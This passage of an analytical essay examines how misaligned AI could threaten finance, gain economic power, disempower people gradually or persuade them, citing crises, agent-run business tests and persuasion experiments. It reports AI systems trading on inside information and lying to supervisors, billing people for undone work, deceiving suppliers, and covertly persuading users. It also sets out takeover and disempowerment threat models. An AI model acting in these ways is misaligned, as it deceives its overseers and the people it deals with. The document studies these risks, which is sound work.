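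They think AI will probably absorb small disturbances in the financial system but make rare crises more extreme. If they are right, a long calm period after AI agents arrive will be weak evidence that the agents are safe. They add that people come to trust AI because of how it performs on ordinary days, but it has learned least about crises, partly because nobody knows in advance how governments and regulators will react. This inexperience seems to only partly count against AI, because most human traders have little experience of crises either, although their mistakes are more varied.

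### Why the size of a shock is a poor guide

Danielsson's lecture slides *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) use the term "double coincidence" for a shock that arrives when the financial system is already short of cash. The shock and the existing strain make each other worse, so an event that would be manageable on a calm day can become systemic. The level of strain therefore matters more than the size of the shock.

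In the run model, for example, if the threshold is 0.30, an event that lowers resilience by 0.1 has little effect on a system that falls from 0.8 to 0.7, but causes a run in one that falls from 0.35 to 0.25.

Danielsson points out that firms and the operators of financial infrastructure contain most cyberattacks on banks, including costly ones, and that these attacks come nowhere near being systemic. An attack that did set off a financial crisis would cost trillions of dollars in lost output, a loss that cannot be estimated from the average cost of past attacks. A rise in the number of attacks does not by itself make a crisis more likely.

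The danger from AI in finance depends largely on conditions that have little to do with AI agents. The Bank of England currently points to an energy shock from the conflict in the Middle East, growing doubts about government debt, and an investment boom in AI itself, whose financing has become complex, circular and opaque. It thinks that together these raise the risk of several things going wrong at once, although it says the British financial system has been resilient so far.

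### Three episodes

The flash crash of May 6, 2010, which began with one investor's automated selling, had the largest fall in prices of the three. American share prices dropped by about 9% at the worst point, most of it within minutes, erasing roughly $1 trillion of market value. The episode lasted about half an hour. An automatic five-second pause in futures trading stopped the fall, buyers came back, and the market closed about 3% down. Exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades made at absurd prices.

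On April 23, 2013, hackers took over the Twitter account of the Associated Press, an American news agency, and posted that explosions at the White House had injured President Barack Obama. The companies in the S&P 500 share index lost about $136 billion of market value in roughly three minutes. The agency and the White House said the report was false, and prices recovered less than ten minutes after the post. Fabricated news can move markets, but reporters outside the White House could check this claim at once.

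Silicon Valley Bank had put much of its customers' money into long-term bonds, which lost value when interest rates rose. On March 8, 2023, it announced that it had lost $1.8 billion selling bonds and planned to raise new capital. The next day customers withdrew $42 billion, and the bank expected them to withdraw another $100 billion the day after. Together, these withdrawals would have taken more than four-fifths of its deposits. Regulators closed the bank on the morning of March 10. Two days later, the government stopped the panic by announcing that it would protect every depositor in full and that the Federal Reserve, the American central bank, would start a new lending programme. The deposit insurer first estimated its own cost at about $20 billion. Another bank, Signature, failed the same weekend, and First Republic failed in May.

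The flash crash caused by far the largest initial loss of these events and Silicon Valley Bank the smallest, but the order is nearly reversed for lasting harm. Prices recovered in 2010 and 2013 because nothing had happened to the companies whose shares people were selling. The bank's losses were real, so no correction or pause could have undone them. A threshold for catastrophe in trillions of dollars only makes sense for losses that last, because otherwise the flash crash would have met it for a few minutes.

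The bank run is also the episode closest to current worries about AI. EconoTimes' *Fed Warns AI Agents Could Speed Bank Runs* (2026) reports that Michael Barr, a governor of the Federal Reserve, warned on November 16 that automated agents might move deposits faster than banks could respond. But Silicon Valley Bank's customers could already move money from their phones, so in the run model $p$ was presumably high and faster agents would have added little. Attention might matter more than speed. Many of those customers were technology companies that shared investors and talked to one another, whereas most people rarely think about whether their bank is sound. An agent that checked this every night for each customer could make ordinary depositors behave more like Silicon Valley Bank's.

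These three episodes provide little evidence of what a determined adversary could do, since each ended partly because nobody was trying to keep it going. The seller in 2010 was hedging, the depositors in 2023 wanted their money back, and the hackers in 2013 posted a single false message that others quickly exposed.

### How much authority AI agents have now

Much of this would be hypothetical if AI agents could not trade or make payments. Britain has unusually good information on whether they can, because the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates the conduct of financial firms, jointly survey the industry. They published their fourth survey, *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), in October.

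DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026) gives the main results. Of 196 firms that responded, 105 answered the detailed questions about agents. Among those 105, the share using agents falls steeply as the agents gain independence:

| What the agents may do | Share of firms |
|---|---|
| Support decisions that people make | 80% |
| Act within rules set in advance | 46% |
| Act alone, but with human approval for certain steps | 22% |
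| Start and carry out actions with little human involvement | 2% |

No more than 9% of the surveyed firms expected to use AI agents to execute trades, start payments or approve outcomes for customers, even within the coming year. The regulators describe the results as evidence only about the firms that took part, which were reporting on themselves. But 凤凰网's *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026), a Chinese news report based on one in the Financial Times, similarly reports that the large firms JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs, Citadel and Bridgewater do not let AI decide on trades by itself.

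The low figure for autonomy is important to the argument about hostile AI because a system that can only recommend needs a person to act on its harmful ideas, but the figure might not stay low. Breeden (2026), the Bank of England's deputy governor for financial stability, said in the speech *Agents of change* that firms' cautious use of autonomous AI in trading "could change quickly", and that relying on a human to check everything agents do was unlikely to be realistic. One reason, according to Danielsson and Uthemann, is that in a competitive market a firm that takes people out of the process can act faster than one that keeps them in.

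Firms' dependence on a few suppliers has grown more than the autonomy of their AI systems. DIGIT reports that outside companies supply 53% of the AI systems that firms consider highly important, up from 35% two years earlier, and that the three largest providers account for 79% of firms' arrangements for cloud services and computing power. A fault at one of these providers could affect many banks even if no AI agent had permission to trade.

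Evidence about the motives of AI traders is thinner. Danielsson and Uthemann cite an experiment in which Scheurer, Balesni and Hobbhahn told a language model to maximize profit and obey securities law. When given private information about a company, the model illegally traded on it and then lied to its supervisors about doing so. This is misalignment in a financial setting, and the lie matters because supervisors rely on honest records. But the model was pursuing the profit it had been told to make, which is very different from attacking the financial system.

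Officials have mostly concentrated on AI agents that do what their owners want. The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee thinks agents have so far had limited use in systemically important functions, according to Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026). It wants safeguards to develop as agents gain authority, and it warns that many agents reacting to the same information could speed up movements of deposits and investments even if each worked as intended. But the Bank also says that recent incidents show how hard it is to align and control agents, individually and in groups, and that cyber and operational risks have become more prominent as a result.

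In August, Andrew Bailey, the Bank's governor, wrote to the G20 group of large economies that the risks of the most advanced AI "will not respect national borders", according to *New AI models pose risk to global financial system* (Fitzgerald, 2026). The Financial Stability Board, an international body chaired by Bailey that coordinates financial regulators, has since set out 12 practices for adopting AI responsibly. These include management oversight, testing and incident handling, according to Business Quarter. Such practices should make individual firms more careful, but it is less clear that they would help if careful firms all sold at once.

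*Project Logos* (2026) announces a simulated market in which language models will manage portfolios alongside conventional programs that follow fixed rules. The Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks, is building it with the Bank of England and Germany's Bundesbank to learn what makes the models' decisions move together and what might dampen the effect. The comparison with fixed-rule programs is useful because some members of an expert group convened by the Bank have asked whether AI trading poses any new risks compared with the trading programs markets have had for decades.

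### Where each barrier stops

Trading halts have the best record of any barrier. A five-second halt was enough to stop the flash crash in 2010, and Danielsson and Uthemann accept that halts have contained the swings caused by high-speed trading programs. They doubt that fixed rules will work as well against systems that can learn to anticipate them. Human investors can also anticipate a halt. China introduced a market-wide halt in January 2016 and suspended it within days, after investors rushed to sell before it could lock them in. Halts also apply only to trading, so they can't stop a bank run. A bank can suspend withdrawals, but doing so confirms its customers' fears.

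Breeden raised the possibility of going further, with guardrails similar to circuit breakers or kill switches that would limit or stop trading across a market if faulty AI models caused a meltdown. In September Bailey called for an AI kill switch (Popowicz, 2026, *Bailey calls for AI kill switch ahead of regulation*). The Bank of England's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026) record that members of the expert group had already pointed out that agents might act too quickly for the usual process of alerting someone with the authority to intervene. Some also worried that a switch could itself do damage, for instance by shutting down a system that payments depend on.

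Switching off only the AI traders has another drawback. Part of the damage in 2010 came from trading programs that stopped at the same time, leaving sellers with hardly anyone to sell to. Switching off AI agents would have a similar effect in a market where they did much of the buying. Stopping all traders avoids this, but the kill switch is then a large trading halt, with the same limits as any other.

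A central bank can deal with the rush for cash directly by creating money in its own currency and lending it to a sound institution that can't find cash elsewhere. In the model's terms, this raises resilience. Such lending worked in 2023 for banks other than Silicon Valley Bank, which had not prepared properly to borrow from the Federal Reserve and could not move enough collateral (the assets that secure a loan) in time.

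Danielsson and Uthemann worry that officials who deliberate over each loan would be too slow in an AI-driven crisis. They propose lending facilities that open automatically when prices fall by a set amount. If AI traders knew that the central bank would step in at a certain point, they would have no reason to adopt strategies that profit only if prices fall further. This could work well against a run driven by expectations, though the loans would not make an insolvent bank solvent. Firms may also take more risk if they can count on a rescue, which could gradually make the financial system somewhat more fragile.

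Deposit insurance removes the reason to run for the depositors it covers. In the model, fully insured depositors stay put, so the largest possible run shrinks to the uninsured share of deposits, and the threshold shrinks in proportion. If half of all deposits are insured, a threshold of 0.40 falls to 0.20. At Silicon Valley Bank, more than 90% of deposits were above the insured limit of $250,000, so insurance would have lowered the threshold only slightly below 0.40. The government ended that run by extending the protection to all depositors, which it could do because the amounts were affordable. Insurance also only prevents withdrawals caused by fear. Software that moved people's savings every night to whichever bank paid slightly more interest would drain deposits even if nobody was afraid.

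These barriers all work only if people know who owns what. If a technical failure or an attack made a bank's records unavailable, the bank could be solvent but unable to pay anyone. The faster someone can put backup records into use, the more protection they provide. Breeden asked whether important firms should have completely separate systems to fall back on, or be able to rebuild damaged ones from scratch. She also suggested that one bank might take over another's basic functions in an emergency, as Ukrainian banks have prepared to do since 2022. She raised all of these as questions for regulators, and it can't yet be assumed that every large bank has such protections.

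Shared suppliers weaken this barrier in particular, because a backup with the same provider as the original may fail along with it. British regulators have legal powers to oversee suppliers that the whole system depends on. Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Says it Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* (2026) quotes Meg Hillier, who chairs Parliament's Treasury Committee, complaining in April that those powers were "sitting unused". A Treasury minister told the committee to expect the first decisions that year on which suppliers the powers would cover.

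Finally, people can reverse transactions. Exchanges did this in 2010, which was possible because relatively few trades needed reversing and their prices were obviously wrong. It is much harder to reverse a sale at a believable price, or a payment that the recipient has already passed on. A later court ruling in a firm's favour does not restore the firm if it has already gone bankrupt. AI agents also create disputes about who is responsible. Business Quarter reports that the Financial Policy Committee regards liability and compensation for automated transactions as unresolved, and that firms will need to be able to establish which system started a transaction, for whom and with what authority.

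### A crisis, an outage and a collapse

A severe financial crisis is the most believable of the possible outcomes, because such crises already happen without AI and have cost trillions of dollars. AI agents could plausibly make one more likely or more severe by selling at the same time or by spreading doubt about an already weak bank. But a hostile AI that tried to cause a crisis couldn't be sure of succeeding, because whether a shock spreads depends on how fragile the financial system is at the time and how central banks respond.

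A long outage, in which people could not make payments for weeks, would require systems at many institutions to fail at the same time and stay down despite separate backups and staff working to restore them. Falling prices would not cause this. Breeden thinks that authorities should treat disruption at several firms at once as more likely than they used to, and mentions the faulty software update from the security company CrowdStrike that disrupted businesses in 2024. According to a summary of the Bank's July report by the trade body UK Finance, the newest models could carry out multi-stage attacks with little human help, but tests did not yet show them reliably defeating well-defended targets. Stronger models have come out since, so those results are now less reassuring.

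An economy can keep going through a long banking outage, as Ireland's did in 1970, when a staff dispute closed the main banks for about six months. People went on writing cheques that no bank could clear, and shopkeepers and publicans who knew their customers accepted them and passed them on. A modern city would find this much harder because it has less cash in circulation and fewer shopkeepers who know whether a customer can pay, and a sudden failure would leave no time to prepare. Some people would probably die if food or medicine stopped moving, but people would start improvising ways around the outage on the first day.

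Past financial crises offer no evidence that an economic collapse could be permanent. American output fell by more than a quarter between 1929 and 1933, and thousands of banks failed, but output passed its earlier peak before the end of the decade. Germany's currency became worthless in 1923, and the government replaced it that November. A financial system is a set of claims on things like factories, farms and skills. Destroying those claims causes terrible hardship, and the political consequences were grave in both countries, but the factories, farms and skills survive and people can draw up new claims on them. The collapse would be permanent only if something prevented people in every country from doing this indefinitely. A hostile AI would need a source of power outside finance to prevent it.

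## Gaining economic power instead of destroying it

For almost any large project, a misaligned AI would need the factories, farms and skills that survive a financial collapse. It might therefore gain more from a working economy than from a ruined one.

Thompson (2025), in *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence*, models an AI that cares only about making as many paperclips as possible. It needs zinc that people own, and it can either buy or steal it. It buys the zinc if people can credibly threaten a severe enough punishment for theft. If they can't punish the AI but can move to a rival one, it has to limit what it takes or they will leave. If they can't leave either, a patient AI still has a reason to let them keep something, because people with nothing left produce less.

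Suppose people produce goods worth 100 a year as long as they keep 60, but stop producing if they lose everything. An AI that seizes everything gets 100 once. Taking 40 every year is worth more to it in total if it values next year's goods at more than 60% of this year's. Thompson concludes that the worst outcome requires a short-sighted AI that people can neither punish nor escape. This is only mildly reassuring, since people who must hand over goods to an AI forever have survived but lost control of their future.

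It also assumes that people produce something the AI wants. Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry*, asks what happens as that stops being true. Let $\theta$ be the fraction of its full output that an AI could achieve without people, and $x_h$ the share of all resources that people need to live as well as they did before AI. An AI that gives people a share $x$ keeps $1-x$ for its own work, so cooperation beats going it alone only if $1-x$ is larger than $\theta$. A deal that leaves both sides better off therefore requires

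$$x_h < 1-\theta$$

Suppose AI makes resources so productive that people could live as well as before on a quarter of them, and that a quarter is also enough to keep them working. An AI that doesn't care about people would then gain by offering them that quarter, as long as it would produce less than 75% as much without them. If it could produce more than that alone, it would offer them the quarter only if they could do it enough damage. Once it needs nobody, they would have to be able to destroy more than a quarter of its output.

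### Earning, managing and becoming indispensable

An AI could gain economic power by earning money, which requires it to sell things for more than they cost. It could also control money that others legally own, as a fund manager does. The amount would depend on how much people entrusted to it, and a system that managed a large pension fund would direct far more money than it could earn from a shop. Or it could become so useful that switching it off would be too disruptive. A system would not need money to reach this position, and could do so without seeking it.

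Public tests mostly measure how well AI models can earn money. Anthropic's *Project Vend* describes a 2025 test in which the company's model Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran a small shop in its San Francisco office for about a month. The model chose the stock, set the prices and dealt with customers, while staff of Andon Labs, a company that evaluates AI safety, filled the shelves. The shop lost money. When a customer offered $100 for a six-pack of a soft drink that cost $15 online, the model said only that it would keep the request in mind. It sold metal cubes for less than it had paid and let customers talk it into discounts. For a time, it told customers to send payments to an account it had made up.

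Newer Claude models did better, and loss-making weeks became rare, according to Anthropic's second *Project Vend* report (2025). One of the most useful changes was making the model check costs and delivery times before quoting a price. Adding a second AI as its boss helped less, since it approved about eight times as many requests for lenient treatment of customers as it refused. The two AIs were also ready to sign an onion contract that a 1958 American law forbids, until an employee intervened. The shopkeeper never had access to a payment interface, so a human checked every purchase. Wall Street Journal reporters testing a similar machine manipulated it into giving away its entire stock, according to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026).

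Andon Labs moved on to larger businesses in April 2026. It leased a café in Stockholm and then put an AI in charge (PYMNTS (2026), *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed*). The AI, which runs on Google's Gemini, obtained permits and advertised for staff. By mid-May it had spent over $16,000 of its $21,000 budget and taken in $5,700 (Landymore (2026), *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop*). It had also ordered 3,000 rubber gloves for a handful of employees, possibly because it had lost track of earlier orders. The AI manager of Andon Labs' San Francisco shop had memory problems too. It dismissed a worker who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts, but had forgotten the policy it wrote itself (Stan (2026), *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker*). Both businesses were still losing money in September because of high rents and wages, according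 to technews (2026), *Andon Labs が Pion を公開した理由*, a Japanese summary of the company's own account.

The newest test, published on December 5, let three of the strongest current models invent their own businesses. Each model started five, with $1,000 and a bank account for each, and ran them for 77 hours. Faisal (2026), in *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours*, gives the results:

| Model | Sales | Revenue | Average loss per business |
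|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0 | $0 | $89 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 11 | $698 | $203 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 1 | $128 | $256 |

In Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, all 15 AI-run businesses lost money, even without counting the cost of running the models. GPT-6.2 Astra came first largely because it spent so little, and it turned away customers who were ready to pay. Fable 5.2's funeral-programme business had the highest revenue, $338, but also the largest loss, $503.

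Three days is too short to show much about whether a business will succeed. Most human founders would also lose money in their first three days, and the test rewarded models that attempted little. The longer record shows improvement, since the best models went from losing money on a vending machine to running one at a profit within a year. In Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, which simulates a year of the same business, GPT-6 Astra turned $500 into about $15,500 on average, though simulated suppliers and customers are evidently easier to deal with than real ones.

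Some models have also cheated while trying to make money. Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026) describes a test in which seven models each received $300, a computer and an instruction to make as much money as possible. After 72 hours they had no revenue, but one had billed strangers more than $12,000 for work it had not done. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that three newer models all deceived their suppliers in the simulated vending business, and one kept goods it had not paid for. Like the model that traded illegally on private information, these models were pursuing the profit they had been told to make. But a more competent model that cheated in the same way could do far more damage.

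There is less evidence about AI control of other people's money. Skyfall AI bought three businesses and put its own AI in charge of them. Stanciuc (2026), in *Skyfall AI launches Steve-001 to run 3 businesses it acquired*, reports that one business's monthly revenue has since risen by 127.7%, while another's is 3% below its level at purchase. Higher revenue does not necessarily mean higher profit, and three businesses are a very small sample, but buying an existing business avoids the difficulty of finding customers from nothing. None of these tests measures how hard it would be for people to do without the AI afterwards.

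### Losing influence without a hostile act

People might lose control of the economy even if no AI tried to take it. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that institutions serve people partly because they depend on people to function. People influence institutions by voting and choosing what to buy, but also, less visibly, by being needed. Companies need workers, who then have wages to spend, and governments need taxpayers, soldiers and officials, any of whom can refuse to cooperate. Wages have made up about 60% of American output for over a century, so most of the country's income has reached people through their work.

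If AI does that work better and more cheaply, companies that keep people in charge lose business to companies that don't. Wages shrink, and governments come to depend on taxes on AI profits instead of taxes on citizens. Kulveit and colleagues compare this to states funded by oil revenue, which have less need to answer to their populations. Automated police and armies would also weaken ordinary people's last resort of refusing orders or revolting. The harm in this account is emergent because nobody has to intend it. Each AI might do exactly what its owner asks, and each owner might have a good reason for using it.

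People might grow richer while making a shrinking share of economic decisions, which Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment. In absolute disempowerment, AI-run businesses would outbid people for land, energy and materials until many couldn't afford necessities. Kulveit and colleagues think this could end in extinction, but for that to happen, governments would also have to let people go without food in an economy that could easily feed them.

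One objection is that people would still own the machines. Shareholders collect dividends without working, so human income need not disappear with human jobs. But most people own few shares, and they would depend on the state to redistribute the profits. Kulveit and colleagues reply that redistribution would give the state economic power over its citizens just when it needed them less. Shareholders would also depend on the government to enforce their ownership.

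Voting can give people power even when the economy doesn't depend on their work. Pensioners do little paid work, yet they are among the most powerful groups of voters in many democracies. Norway remained a democracy after becoming rich from oil, though it had been one long before. These examples suggest that established institutions can outlast the need that helped create them. But Norway still relies on people to staff the offices, courts and police forces that carry out what voters decide, so the examples don't settle whether voting would still protect people if AI did those jobs.

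Regulation could slow the process by keeping people in certain jobs or limiting what AI may decide, but companies have an incentive to lobby against such rules, and a country that adopts them may fall behind one that doesn't. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that the argument includes only feedback that makes matters worse. People who lose their jobs organise, vote and sometimes riot, and few societies in history have slid towards disaster without serious opposition. The objection seems right that the decline wouldn't be smooth, but it doesn't show that the opposition would win or that the conflict itself would be harmless. There is a strong case that AI will weaken people's bargaining position, but it is much less certain that the loss would be permanent, especially if people begin to resist while institutions still need them.

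### What the law and ownership can prevent

Under present law an AI system can't own property, make a contract or sue, although a corporation can do all three. In every business test above, a company or its staff acted on the AI's behalf. An AI system would therefore need a person or company to hold any wealth it gained. That holder might be honest, as Andon Labs was when it signed the café's lease. The holder would have the legal right to take the money back, but that protects people only if the holder notices a problem and is willing to give up the income.

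Some scholars want to remove this barrier. Salib and Goldstein (2026) argue in *AI Rights for Human Safety* that without legal rights, AIs and people each do best by disempowering the other, even though both would lose heavily from the conflict. If AIs could own property and enforce contracts, they would have something to gain from peaceful trade. *Against Coercion* (2026) goes further, proposing that an AI should own the computers it runs on so that nobody could legally take them away. Such rights would make compliance more attractive to a misaligned system, but would also let it build up resources without a person holding them on its behalf. Mohseni notes that Salib and Goldstein set aside the most capable AIs, which may need nothing from people.

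Banks and payment firms generally have to establish who their customers are and who owns the companies that open accounts, which makes it hard for an AI to hold money without a person behind it. But these checks reveal little about who makes the decisions. If a real owner openly lets an AI run a business, a bank may have no reason to object. Monitoring account activity can catch more. In Bottleneck Labs' test, for instance, service providers blocked one agent's emails because it was sending so many.

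Courts can freeze assets, but someone first has to bring a case and show grounds for it, which is difficult if the AI has earned the money legally. Freezing a company's accounts also hurts its workers, suppliers and customers. In Thompson's model, people punish theft only if they lose less by doing so than they lost to the theft. Large banks already pose this problem. In 2012 American prosecutors agreed to a $1.9 billion settlement with HSBC over money laundering instead of taking it to trial, and the next year the attorney general told senators that the size of some banks made them difficult to prosecute, because charges might harm the economy. An AI that ran hospitals or power grids could have similar protection even if it operated openly.

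Advanced chips and data centres are harder to acquire than money because few companies control them. Jedlička lists seven American technology giants and a handful of other firms as controlling leading AI research. An AI could not easily build a rival supply in secret, and a government would have to deal with only a few companies to restrict the AI's computing power. But those companies also earn money from running AI, and their customers depend on the same machines, so stopping one system could be expensive for people who had never used it.

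## How persuasive AI is, in experiments and in ordinary life

Even if an AI were expensive to switch off, its owners, customers and regulators could still choose to bear the cost. Their choice would depend on what they believed about the AI, and they might get much of their information from the AI itself.

The word "persuasion" covers three things here. An AI might change one person's opinion in a conversation. It might shift the opinions of a whole population, which also requires reaching many people. Or it might get someone to take a particular action, such as signing a petition or approving a payment, which people can do without changing their opinions. Most experiments measure changes of opinion after a single conversation, but most routes from persuasion to a catastrophe would need a shift in a population or a particular action.

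### What one conversation can do

*The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, December 2025) reports the largest experiments on AI conversations, in which 76,977 British adults discussed a total of 707 political issues with 19 language models. Participants rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100, talked about it for an average of nine minutes with a model instructed to argue for one side, and then rated it again. Those who talked to one of the leading models of the time moved about 10 points towards its side, compared with people who had no such conversation. Talking with OpenAI's GPT-4.5 moved people about 50% further than reading a 200-word message it had written, which moved them 6.9 points.

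The researchers also varied how they trained and instructed the models, and estimated how much each change added:

| Change | Extra effect, in points |
|---|---|
| A newer version of OpenAI's GPT-4o, similar in size but with different final training | 3.5 |
| Generating at least 12 replies each time and sending the one that a second model rated most persuasive (open models only) | 2.3 |
| Telling the model to use facts and evidence | 2.3 |
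| Ten times as much computing power in the main training | 1.6 |
| Giving the model personal information about the participant | 0.4 |

Personalisation, which features in many warnings about AI propaganda, had the smallest effect. A model's size mattered more, but less than what developers did with it after its initial training. Choosing the most persuasive of several possible replies made a small open model, which could run on a laptop, at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. Restricting access to the largest models would therefore not prevent people from using persuasive AI.

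The changes that worked best all led the models to make more factual claims. Each additional claim was associated with about 0.3 points of extra persuasion. Models told to appeal to people's moral values did worse than models told only to be as persuasive as possible.

Claims became less accurate as the models became more persuasive. Across all the conversations, 81% of claims were accurate, but for the newer version of GPT-4o only 62% were accurate when it was told to use facts and evidence, compared with 78% otherwise. The false claims do not seem to have made the models more persuasive, because telling one model to make things up lowered its accuracy without making it more convincing. The models may have made more false claims because they made more claims overall, and a model that makes more than 25 in one conversation could easily run short of true ones. A hostile AI might therefore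 be able to persuade people without lying, by using true facts and leaving out the inconvenient ones, which would be harder for a fact-checker to catch.

### Against expert humans

These numbers are hard to interpret without knowing how well a skilled person would do. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI models with 56 elite competitive debaters, including four world champions. The debaters chose the issues, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. They moved people by 8.3 points, and the AI models moved them by 4.6 points more than the debaters did. The gap narrowed but did not close after the debaters had eight hours of coaching, in which they could practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place.

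The AI's lead came from how much it wrote and how quickly. It replied almost instantly with 294 words on average, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers held the AI to roughly human length and speed, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37, and did no better than the coached debaters. They limited length and speed together, so it is unclear which mattered more.

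An AI's ability to write more than people can still matters outside an experiment, because nothing there forces it to write slowly. But this advantage might not carry over to speech, because nobody can take in 294 words in a second. Human persuaders could also narrow the gap by pasting in prepared text, which the experiment did not allow.

The share of a persuader's claims that were false also had almost no relation to whether participants felt that the persuader had lied or made things up.

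### From opinions to actions

Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, tested whether AI could get people to sign real petitions with their names and email addresses. In the second of two experiments, a conversation of about seven minutes raised the share who signed by 19.7 percentage points, compared with a conversation about something else.

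The models that changed opinions most were not the ones that got the most signatures. Of eight strategies, supplying information about the issue was among the best for changing opinions but the worst for getting signatures, although it still raised signing by 16.2 points. Opinions changed mainly among people who had not supported the petition. The extra signatures came mainly from people who already supported it, so the AI was largely getting people to act on views they already held.

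If enough people already favour something that would help a hostile AI, the AI may only have to prompt them to act. But the petition results are weak evidence that an AI could get people to do things they oppose.

The strongest result on behaviour is about charitable donations. In the experiments with expert persuaders, the AI also competed with 18 canvassers from a firm that had spent seven years raising money for the charity Save the Children. Participants could donate any part of a £1 bonus. The canvassers raised the average donation by 6.6 pence and the AI by 21.3 pence. When the researchers gave participants another £1 about four and a half months later, neither effect was detectable.

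People in these experiments were giving up only a few pence or an email address. The results can't show how many people would risk their job, and possibly prison, to help an AI break the rules at a bank or a power company.

Average effects are also a poor guide when an AI needs only one person to act. It could ask many people, but everyone who refused would be a potential witness. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 1% of the people it approached would do something seriously wrong, 5% would report the request and the rest would ignore it. There would then be a one-in-six chance that someone complied before anyone reported the request. This is why it matters that people know where to report a strange request and that someone follows it up.

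### Eight weeks of ordinary use

Participants in all these experiments were paid volunteers who had agreed to a conversation on a set subject. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested what happens when people use a chatbot for their own purposes. They built a general-purpose chatbot and recruited 3,160 registered voters from three American states to use it. After four weeks, the chatbot began covertly arguing with one group about universal basic income, a regular payment from the government to everyone. For the next eight weeks, it argued against each user's own view whenever the subject fitted naturally into a conversation. A second group used an ordinary version throughout and then had one openly persuasive conversation about basic income. A third group received no persuasion.

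The researchers measured the effects in standard deviations, a unit based on how widely people's opinions vary. Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, while the single open conversation moved them by 0.36, about ten times as much. In a hypothetical vote on paying everyone $1,500 a month, the open conversation would have shifted the result by 21 percentage points and the covert persuasion by about one, which is too little to distinguish from zero.

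One explanation is that the subject rarely came up. Only 60% of the people in the covert group ever had a conversation that mentioned basic income, and the figure would have been lower if the researchers had not added economic news and suggested topics to the chatbot's home page partway through. If those conversations were the only way the chatbot could influence anyone, the effect on each person it reached was

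$$\frac{0.034}{0.60} \approx 0.057$$

Velez and colleagues estimated it slightly higher, at 0.068. They counted only conversations in which the chatbot argued for its assigned side. Being in the covert group raised the chance of having such a conversation by 51 percentage points.

Both figures are less than a fifth of 0.36. If the chatbot had reached everyone with equally weak messages, the effect would at most have doubled, and one open conversation would still have had over five times the effect. Most of the difference came from the messages themselves. A typical covert conversation contained about 54 words on basic income, compared with 212 in the open one. Users whose earlier conversations had offered the most openings had more than twice as many conversations in which the chatbot tried to persuade them as those with the fewest, but were no more persuaded.

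The chatbot could have argued at greater length, but users noticed even the restrained version. They rated it slightly more biased than the ordinary chatbot and were slightly less willing to recommend it or keep using it, although they did not use it any less during the experiment. Outside auditors could also detect covert persuasion by regularly asking a chatbot the same questions and comparing its answers.

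The experiment may overstate what a determined system could do, because Velez and colleagues picked an issue on which few Americans have firm views and paid people to have at least ten conversations a week. But it may instead understate this, because they did not train the models specifically to persuade, and participants knew they were in a study that might expose them to persuasion. A hostile AI might also argue for something that comes up more often than basic income, such as trusting AI.

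### Exposure, effect and persistence

The contrast between the two kinds of experiment is easier to see if total influence is split into three factors. Let $e$ be the share of a population that a message reaches, $d$ its average immediate effect on the people it reaches, and $r(t)$ the fraction of that effect left after time $t$. The average shift across the whole population is then

$$\Delta(t) = e \times d \times r(t)$$

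If an AI's conversations with 1% of a country's people shifted their opinions by 12.9 points, the national average would move by about 0.13 points. A message that shifted opinions by only half a point but reached 60% of people would move the average by 0.30 points.

Ben Tappin argues in *For Digital Mass Persuasion, Exposure Matters More Than Persuasiveness* (2025) that the most influential messages in real campaigns are usually ordinary ones that a great many people see. His reason is that popular content often reaches tens or hundreds of times as many people as typical content, but a highly persuasive message is rarely tens of times as persuasive as an average one.

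Exposure also costs money. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) estimated that changing one voter's mind by chatbot would cost $48–74, including the cost of getting voters to take part, compared with about $100 for conventional campaigning. But it found that conventional campaigns are much easier to expand, because advertisements can reach people who would never discuss politics with a chatbot. The models it tested were older and only about as persuasive as campaign advertisements. More persuasive models would lower the cost of changing a mind, but they would not make people more willing to have these conversations.

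This is one reason to doubt that persuasive AI will soon decide elections. Simon, in *AI is persuasive, but that's not the real problem for democracy*, thinks that outcome "isn't even close" and worries more about a steady loss of trust in institutions. The doubt seems justified for an AI that has to find its own audience, for example through a network of fake accounts. It is weaker for a system that hundreds of millions of people already use, because that system has an audience others must pay to reach. Even so, most conversations give it no opening to discuss politics. Velez and colleagues cite Anthropic figures showing that elections or voting came up in about 0.5% of American conversations with its Claude models in late September 2026.

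Persistence is the least understood of the three factors. In the experiments from December 2025, between 36% and 42% of the effect of talking with GPT-4o remained after a month. When researchers followed up five to ten months later with the people who had talked with AI models or expert humans, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the humans' effect was no longer detectable.

An AI that talks to the same people again and again might make up for this fading. Suppose each monthly conversation adds 10 points and 40% of whatever has built up survives to the next month. The total would level off at

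$$\frac{10}{1-0.4} \approx 17 \text{ points}$$

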